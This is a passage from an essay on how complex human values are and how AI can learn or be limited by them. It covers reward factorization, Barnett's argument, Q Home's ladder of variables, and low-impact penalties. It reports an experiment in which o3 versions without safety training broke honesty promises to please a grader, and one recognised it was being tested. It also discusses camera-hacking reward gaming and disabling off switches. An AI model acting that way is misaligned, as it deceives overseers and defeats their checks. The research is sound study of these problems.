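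A machine that learns why Miriam wants to be vaccinated can infer that she would also like her colleagues to stay at home when they are ill. A machine that learns only a score for each outcome can't infer this, and it might wrongly conclude that she enjoys being vaccinated. In the terms used here, only *r* describes her values. If *r* is short, that short description and a good model of her beliefs are enough to derive her attitudes to any number of new outcomes.

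De Font-Reaulx goes too far in concluding that human values are not irreducibly complex. His structure explains why people would hate nearly any unprecedented catastrophe, since it would destroy so much that they already care about. That is reassuring, because catastrophes are where mistakes do the most harm. But the cases that worried Yudkowsky, such as a mind that replays one excellent experience forever, are hard because they depend on what people want for its own sake. If the items on Frankena's list don't reduce to one another, *r* still has to include them all. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a machine should do when a wish depends on a mistake, as when a man wants to smoke only because he believes it is harmless.

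### Complexity given a language model

A machine that has already read a large part of what people have written is in a much better position than one that starts from nothing. Let *M* be a language model trained on human text. A complete description of someone's values could consist of the model and whatever one has to add to it, so

*K*(values) ≤ *K*(*M*) + *K*(values | *M*) + *C*

The first term on the right may be billions of bits long, but the engineer who uses the model only has to write the second.

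Such a model also has access to many of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing. Novels, letters and court reports are full of sentences such as "he meant to apologise but lost his nerve", which separate what someone wanted from what he did. Treating these sentences as evidence of what people want, and not just as more behaviour, requires a further assumption, but a short one.

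The superficial alignment hypothesis is the idea that a language model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from its first stage of training, on huge amounts of text, and that later training mostly brings them out. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how much one has to add to a model. It defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance on it. With access to a pretrained model, programs of a few kilobytes were enough for strong performance in mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions.

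The same research compared models at different stages of training. After the first stage, strong performance was possible but could require a program of megabytes or gigabytes. After later training, the program required was smaller than a kilobyte. By the PAC formula, learning a one-kilobyte program, or 8,000 bits, takes at most about 550,000 examples, while learning a ten-megabyte program could take more than five billion.

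Of the three tasks, following instructions is the closest to serving people's values, but it is not the same. The final figure of less than a kilobyte also leaves out the information that the later training puts into the model. A short program that scores well may still get something important wrong. Yudkowsky's imagined specification of worthwhile happiness was also about a kilobyte long, and he worried about the last 50 bytes.

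### A few numbers for each person

Other researchers have tried to describe how one person's preferences differ from another's. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), the score that person *i* gives to an answer *y* to a question *x* is a weighted sum of *J* basic scores that are the same for everyone:

*r*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*, *y*) = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *λ*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>*j*</sup> *φ*<sup>*j*</sup>(*x*, *y*)

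A network learns the basic scores *φ*<sup>*j*</sup> from data. A score might measure something like brevity or warmth, but it need not have a name. Only the weights *λ*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>*j*</sup> differ from person to person. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for brevity and 0.2 for warmth, and another scores 0.3 for brevity and 0.8 for warmth. Someone who gives brevity a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 2 rates the answers at 1.3 and 1.9 and prefers the second.

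Several systems use this idea to adapt to new people quickly. *LoRe* (2025) keeps the basic scores fixed and fits only the weights to a few of the new person's choices. The method in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) needs a few dozen pairs of answers ranked by the person. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a network that estimates the weights in a single pass, without further training, and tracks how uncertain they are.

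Ten weights of eight bits each come to only 80 bits, so it makes sense that a few dozen choices are informative. But these systems predict which of two chatbot answers someone will prefer, and that has little to do with most of what people care about. One common test dataset, PersonalLLM, consists of simulated people whose preferences are mixtures of existing scoring models, so a few numbers are bound to describe them well.

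*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that values are learnable only if they have few dimensions. The essay uses a formula by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches an expert and infers what the expert is trying to achieve. The expert's reward is a weighted sum of *k* known features. To do almost as well as the expert, it is enough for the machine to see

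*m* ≥ (2*k* / (*ε*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *γ*)<sup>2</sup>)) ln(2*k*/*δ*)

demonstrations, where *γ* is a number below 1 that sets how far ahead the expert plans. With the essay's choices of *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05, this gives:

| How far ahead the expert plans | 10 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps | 1.2 million | 210 million |
| About 100 steps | 120 million | 21 billion |

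*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* concludes from numbers like the last one that learning complex values would be hopeless. This doesn't follow, because the formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, not a necessary one. The formula does show that values with fewer dimensions have a much better guarantee.

Some experiments suggest that language models represent moral judgements in very few dimensions. Researchers who trained models to write insecure code found that the models also began to give harmful medical advice and praise Hitler. One or a few directions in the models' internal activity often controlled this change. A commenter on the essay pointed out that this doesn't make goodness simple, since a model may also have a single direction for elephants, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number. Similarly, the list of personal weights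 is short only if the basic scores are already known, and the network that computes those scores may have hundreds of millions of parameters.

AI companies now rely on short descriptions of how their models should behave. Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models, written in ordinary English, and OpenAI has published a similar document, the Model Spec. In Anthropic's original method, a model used written principles to criticise and compare its own answers, and training then favoured the better ones. Even a constitution of 50,000 words would contain only about 300,000 bits, at one bit per character. It can be this short because it uses words such as "harm" and "honest" without defining them for a reader who knows nothing about people. But the companies also use a great deal of other training, so the document's length doesn't measure everything they had to add.

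### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, thinks that language models have made one part of alignment much easier. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, an essay from 2023, he distinguishes three things that an AI might do:

- understand what people value
- provide a function that anyone can consult to find out how good an outcome is
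- try to bring about good outcomes

Barnett's claim is about the middle one. An AI that merely understood people's values might lie about them or stay silent. But GPT-4, the leading model at the time, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant instead of what they literally said. He expected that people could soon ask such a model about almost any outcome and get an answer about as good as an average person's.

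Barnett argues that this should have surprised researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of them, Nate Soares, had used the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia* as a fairly realistic picture of AI. Mickey Mouse tells the broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. In 2010, Yudkowsky had approved of the remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Barnett concludes that the complexity of value shows only that an AI has to learn values from data, since nobody can write them out by hand.

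An Arbital page that Barnett quotes anticipated part of this. It suggests that a rule for working out human values from all the available evidence could be much simpler than a description of the values themselves, though it adds that every formal proposal for such a rule had quickly failed. A language model does much of what such a rule was meant to do, although it is not a formal proposal.

Barnett is right about ordinary judgements, and models have improved greatly since GPT-4. His conclusion is less secure if "values" means what people would want after learning and reflecting much more, as in Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. A model that answers as well as an average person might also fail if a powerful machine searched through billions of strange outcomes for the one the model rated highest. The machine would be likely to find an outcome that the model had misjudged, like the cook's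 100 grams of salt.

### Knowing what people want without wanting it

The usual reply to Barnett is that an AI can represent human values accurately without adopting them. In a passage that Barnett quotes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't start to think contraceptives are wrong. Barnett accepts the distinction and says he is not arguing that GPT-4 cares about human values.

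An experiment from July 2026 shows that the distinction matters in practice. Companies train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program called a grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether this teaches models to do what their developers want or to do whatever the models believe the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both lead to the same behaviour, so no number of training examples can show which one a model has learned.

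The researchers separated the two by changing what the models believed. They used versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty but the grader rewarded finishing the task, and another copy on documents that reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a task it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

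| Version of the model | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In the first condition, the late version broke its promise even though the documents had also taught it that the company's leaders wanted honesty. Its written reasoning sometimes acknowledged the conflict. Højmark and colleagues found a similar average trend across 14 coding tests, in which the preferences concerned harmless matters such as which kind of quotation mark to use. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and developers, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little during training.

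These versions had no safety training, so the results do not show that the models people use behave like this. The preferences in the experiment were also those of a company's leaders, not human values in general. But the experiment is good evidence that a model can represent what its developers want and still act on something else, and that more training can make this worse.

It is also hard to check whether a model has adopted the values it can describe, because good behaviour is compatible with more than one goal. Armstrong and Mindermann made much the same point about people. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues published, a model recognised that it was being tested and decided to side with the users because it thought the graders would reward this.

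## Using human-scale variables to set goals and limits for AI

In the discussion below *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, Q Home proposes to "draw a box around human values" and tell an AI not to mess up the contents, even if it can't identify which of them people value. A homeowner does something similar when she tells a removal crew to take the furniture and leave everything else as it was. The crew can follow that instruction without knowing which ornament came from her grandmother.

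The method would avoid much of the difficulty of learning preferences from data, but only for a machine that carries out limited tasks, not for one that decides how the world should be. It depends on the comprehension principle and on Q Home's further claim that a few simple properties determine how easy a variable is. Q Home has not formalized the method mathematically, and nobody has tested it.

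### The ladder of variables

The method begins with Q Home's ranking of variables from *V*<sub>1</sub>, the easiest, to *V*<sub>*n*</sub>, the hardest. It then has four steps:

1. Search for the model that best predicts the world using only variables from *V*<sub>1</sub>.
2. Search for a model made of *V*<sub>2</sub> variables that predicts better, then one made of *V*<sub>3</sub> variables, and so on.
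3. Match the objects in each model with objects in the next.
4. Set the AI a task in terms of an easy model, and let it pursue the task only through variables up to a chosen class.

The harder classes can predict more because their variables have to meet fewer conditions. An early model of a pan on a stove might contain only the pan, the water and the steam. A later one might add currents and bubbles, and so predict when the pan will boil over. Whatever the last model leaves out is noise, which the AI has to predict but should not manipulate.

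The third step is a version of the pointers problem. Q Home expects it to be manageable because each model differs only slightly from the one before, but that holds only if the ranking has no large gaps.

### Animals and their images

The February 2025 post *Half-baked idea* describes an AI that watches a room full of animals through a camera. Its designer wants it to care about the animals, but it might care about their images instead, in which case a recording would satisfy its goal just as well.

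*Stable Pointers to Value II* describes the same failure in a system that learns from examples what counts as building a bridge. The system could play a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. Having the system judge states of its world model instead of camera images helps, but another problem remains. People labelled the examples, so the rule "whatever people labelled as bridge-building" fits them at least as well as the intended rule. Adding examples can't rule out that rule, because people would have to label an example both yes and no to contradict it.

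Q Home's method avoids this at first by not using labels. The images of the animals move continuously and have certain sizes and relative speeds. The AI searches for a model of the world containing objects with these properties, and ideally finds clouds of atoms that move as the animals do. But a model containing only the camera's screen would also fit, since the patches of colour on it move the same way. Q Home therefore asks for the model with the most objects of this kind. The world is full of animals and other objects that never appear on camera, so a model of the screen alone should contain fewer objects than a model of the world.

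The AI could still cheat by filling its model with imaginary animals. To prevent this, Q Home wants to limit the complexity of the models and to count only the objects that matter in a particular situation, but has no exact rule for either.

Q Home also imagines a video game in which everything is made of small coloured balls and the player wants to push boxes to a certain place. Each time the player moves, a pseudorandom number generator uses the new position to decide which balls swap places. The player therefore constantly affects individual balls but can't control them, whereas a box goes where the player pushes it. An AI that looked for things the player can control should pick out the boxes rather than the balls, the picture on the screen or the particles of light.

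A commenter on the February post objected that the AI might find the chosen properties in atoms, quantum fields or a person's cells. The commenter doubted that anyone could get a machine to assign these properties the way people would without communicating with people. Q Home replied that the method is only for finding physical things, not for modelling desires or teaching morals, and that things people can easily interact with should have a simple definition.

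This reply works for atoms, because nobody can move them one at a time. But a dog's shadow moves as smoothly as the dog, and people can easily move it by moving the dog or the lamp. The method would probably find both the dog and its shadow, and someone would still have to tell the AI which one to look after. Using labelled examples to do this would bring back the problem with the bridge.

### Pink cars

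Arbital's *Low impact* considers an AI that has to paint all cars pink and otherwise change as little as possible. If it tried to minimise every change, it might obscure people's vision so that they didn't notice the colour. Similarly, an AI that cured cancer might kill enough people to keep the death rate constant. If the designers instead exempted all the consequences of completing the task, the car-painting AI could cover the cars with microscopic pink machines that keep copying themselves and eat some bystanders.

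People don't mind noticing that their cars are pink, but they do mind being eaten. Arbital points out that the line between acceptable and bad consequences depends on human values, which designers had hoped to avoid specifying. Q Home would draw the line by difficulty instead:

| Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|
| Making cars pink with paint | Making cars look pink by arranging water droplets in the air into an illusion |
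| Changing people's state of mind because they notice a pink car | Changing it through strange subliminal effects of the car |
| Using as few drops of paint as possible | Minimising the effect on individual atoms |

This rule would exclude the self-copying machines if they work in ways that people can't easily follow. But it would not stop an AI from knocking down a garage to reach the car inside, or from keeping the death rate constant with a hammer, because both are at least as easy to understand as painting. Q Home expects that people could also instruct such an AI to protect them from being killed, brainwashed or disempowered, without a very precise definition of "human" or "brainwashing". That seems plausible for killing, but less so for brainwashing, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary persuasion. The ladder restricts the AI's methods, but people still have to specify the harms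 it could do with ordinary methods.

The rule may also forbid too much. Q Home notes that easy variables often contain hard ones. For example, the effects of flu on the body are complicated, but how people catch it and who has it are much easier to work out. An AI could therefore use simple signs to look for unusual sources of complicated effects. But to design a new flu drug, it would probably have to work with the complicated effects directly. The commenter plex, who liked the idea, thought the restriction would probably limit an AI's power a lot.

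### Stones in front of a camera

In Q Home's third example, a superintelligent robot is rewarded when cameras show it piling up stones, but its designers want a real pile. The robot could earn the reward by piling up the stones or by hacking the cameras to show false video. Hacking involves variables that are much harder to comprehend than the movement of stones, so a robot restricted to the easier classes of variables would have to build the pile.

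Q Home generalizes from this that an agent that uses only easy variables can't cheat a measure of success unless something starts to exploit harder ones. If someone else hacked the cameras, moving real stones would suddenly stop earning reward, and the robot could notice and report this. People could also make exceptions. If the robot had to steal stones from an enemy, they might let it hack the enemy's cameras but no others.

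The same idea applies to judging video-game players by how fast they finish. A player might save time with a glitch, perhaps by hitting a wall several times until the character shoots across the level. Q Home expects at least one of three warning signs in such cases: the character breaks the game's normal rules of movement, the player does things that look pointless in any simple model of the game, or a small change in a series of harmless actions changes the result in a way that no simple model explains.

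But cheating isn't always complicated. The robot could hold a photograph of a pile of stones in front of each camera, which is easier than carrying stones. Q Home's claim assumes that people choose the measure with minimal competence, and Q Home might say that choosing cameras a photograph can fool doesn't meet that standard. In that case, the designers have to think of the simple tricks themselves, and the ladder protects them only from complicated ones. This would still be useful, because people are much better at anticipating simple tricks.

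### If holograms become as easy as paint

Charlie Steiner, who also objected that measures of simplicity depend on the choice of language, thought technology would undermine the pink-car example. An AI that started with no technology could probably learn to manipulate people before it could recreate a paint company's supply chain. If "easy" depends on what is available, the AI will switch from paint to a hologram or to manipulating people once technology makes that easy.

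Q Home answers by separating how hard a technology is to comprehend from how much it costs:

- If it is as hard to comprehend as manipulating people, the AI should either not build it or keep people almost perfectly isolated from it. Making paint may involve complicated chemistry, for example, but people need only come into contact with the paint.
- If it is easier to comprehend but more expensive, people can let the AI use more resources.
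- If people have already built something that affects them in complicated ways, such as a drug, this does not give the AI permission to build more things like it.

This deals well with manipulation, which stays hard to comprehend however easy it becomes to carry out. It works less well for the hologram. If a projector made a car look pink at the press of a button, the car's owner would comprehend it as well as the caveman comprehends his spear. To exclude the hologram, Q Home would have to require her to comprehend the projector's inner workings but not the chemistry of the paint. The owner could say that she wants the surface of the car to be pink, but then her instruction, rather than the ladder, would exclude the hologram.

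Steiner also warned that such a loose measure makes it easy to reach hopeful conclusions. Q Home agreed that it was too early to be convinced, but thought the idea original and probable enough to deserve attention.

### Reaching the same result with unfamiliar concepts

TsviBT doubted that anyone could tell which concepts an AI was using to get something done. An AI forbidden to flatter people might develop an unfamiliar concept, some mixture of timing, tone and word choice, that has the same effect. TsviBT called this the conceptual Doppelgänger problem and thought it would be especially hard to solve if the overseers couldn't use the forbidden concepts themselves.

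Q Home answers that an AI could not hide a complicated concept among simple ones if it thought in the special language that makes complexity measurable. Q Home would then build a series of AIs, each slightly more complex than the last. People would check the simplest, and each AI would check the next.

For example, suppose one AI treats a diamond as a basic object and the next, more complex AI models it as a cloud of atoms. If a program can find the cloud that corresponds to the diamond, the simpler AI can tell which of the more complex AI's plans would preserve the diamond. Telling whether a plan does anything unnecessary to the diamond is harder, and Q Home admits that this might require another insight.

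TsviBT suspected that the proposal moved the hard part of the problem around without solving it, because a chain of simpler AIs would have to judge the plans of the most complex AI, which could know things that no human knows. TsviBT wrote that requiring the AI to think in a special language and still be useful was "almost just a restatement of the whole alignment problem". Q Home largely accepted this but replied that the measure of ease shows what such a language should be like.

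Q Home also compares the simpler AI to a patient who doesn't understand the human body. If a doctor says "I want to change something in your body, and I haven't considered whether it's necessary", the patient knows enough to refuse. But a dishonest doctor would not say this. Q Home claims that a program could extract the same information without relying on the doctor's honesty, but only if both minds consist of variables from the ladder. TsviBT is therefore right that most of the work lies in designing the language, which Q Home has not done.

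### Penalising large changes

Other researchers had already tried to limit what an AI changes without first teaching it human values. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, came closest to Q Home's idea. They give the AI the goal

*U* = *u* − *μR*

where *u* measures success at the task, *R* measures the AI's impact on the world, and *μ* determines how much impact matters. To define *R*, they describe the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If *V* is a complete list of values for these variables, then

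*R* = max<sub>*V*</sub> |*P*(*V* | AI on) − *P*(*V* | AI off)|

The AI has a low impact if switching it on hardly changes the probability of any such list. The AI estimates these probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure the variables. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that an AI powerful enough to control the world could set all the variables to any values, so the penalty has to keep it from gaining that much power.

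The choice of variables matters. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, repeat Armstrong's example of an AI that slightly unbalances the Earth and so shifts the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass moved, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. Q Home's ladder doesn't solve this, because planets move slowly and smoothly and are easy to follow. However, Naiff and Goel think a machine could learn what counts as a large change more easily than it could learn values. Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a major event, even though they would have disagreed about whether it was good. Also, an AI that overestimates its impact merely does less than it could.

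### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation does not need a list of important variables. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the AI a set of extra goals and penalise any action that changes how well it could achieve them. Let *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) be how well the AI could achieve goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then did its best, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. The reward becomes

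*R*<sub>AUP</sub>(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* · Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, ∅)| / Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, ∅)

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a robot scores 10, 6 and 4 on three extra goals if it does nothing, and 7, 6 and 2 if it pushes a crate into a corner. The scores change by 5 in total, out of 20. With *λ* at 0.67, as in most of the experiments, the push costs it about 0.17.

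The extra goals can be random because many goals have the same requirements. A broken vase, for instance, interferes with every goal that involves vases. Turner and colleagues usually used 30 random goals, but as few as five were enough.

They tested the method in five small grid worlds. The AI had to avoid pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off switch, putting a vase back on a conveyor belt after rescuing it, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone.

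| Method | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Crate, person, off switch |
| Full method | None |
| Penalty only for reduced abilities | Off switch |
| Comparison with a world in which the AI never acted | Vase |
| Comparison with the starting state | Off switch, pallet |

If an AI is penalised for differences from a world in which it never acted, it has a reason to put a rescued vase back where it will fall and break, because the vase would have broken in that world. The full method avoids this by comparing acting with doing nothing at each step. It also penalises increases in ability, because an AI that avoids being shut down keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost.

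A version that looked only one step ahead also failed the off-switch test. If the AI does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so disabling it immediately seems to make little difference. In a simple example where the one extra goal is staying switched on, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1, but it would be 250 if the comparison were with actually being shut down.

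A year later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The experiment used a single extra goal, which a small neural network generated after random exploration. The side effects were disturbances to patterns of green cells, which the task reward ignored. The table compares the method with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

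| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells | 28% as many | Higher |
| Build grey cells among more green ones | 63% as many | Lower |
| Build grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% as many | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% as many | About the same |

A cruder penalty for any change from the starting state prevented more side effects in two of the tasks. But when yellow cells kept appearing, the AI with that penalty wandered around and usually earned nothing.

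These are good results for a method with no information about which cells matter, but the worlds were very simple, and doing nothing was always possible and usually harmless. In a self-driving car on a bend, doing nothing causes a crash. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related proposal by Kosoy that avoids this problem because its baseline is an AI that always delegates to a human. Naiff and Goel also point out that an AI forbidden to increase its own power could build a second machine without that limit.

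The ladder and the penalty could work together. Turner and colleagues suggest that extra goals related to the task, such as handling vases or cleaning, might work better than random ones. Goals defined by easy variables, such as being able to move the furniture or open the doors, would protect many of the things people care about, but an AI that could make perfect copies of a grandmother's letters could still replace the originals, since the copies would be just as easy to move and read.

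Later work has changed the penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalises only negative changes, a choice that failed the off-switch test in 2019. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the idea to AI agents that write code and play text-based games. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes low impact the fourth of five goals in strict order of priority, after deferring to people, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth, but ahead of the task. Nayebi proved that an AI with these goals would wait for human approval in a simple one-round game, and that small errors in learning the goals would cause only a limited risk of failure. The proof assumes that the AI has learned the goals almost correctly, which for low impact means recognising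 the changes that matter.
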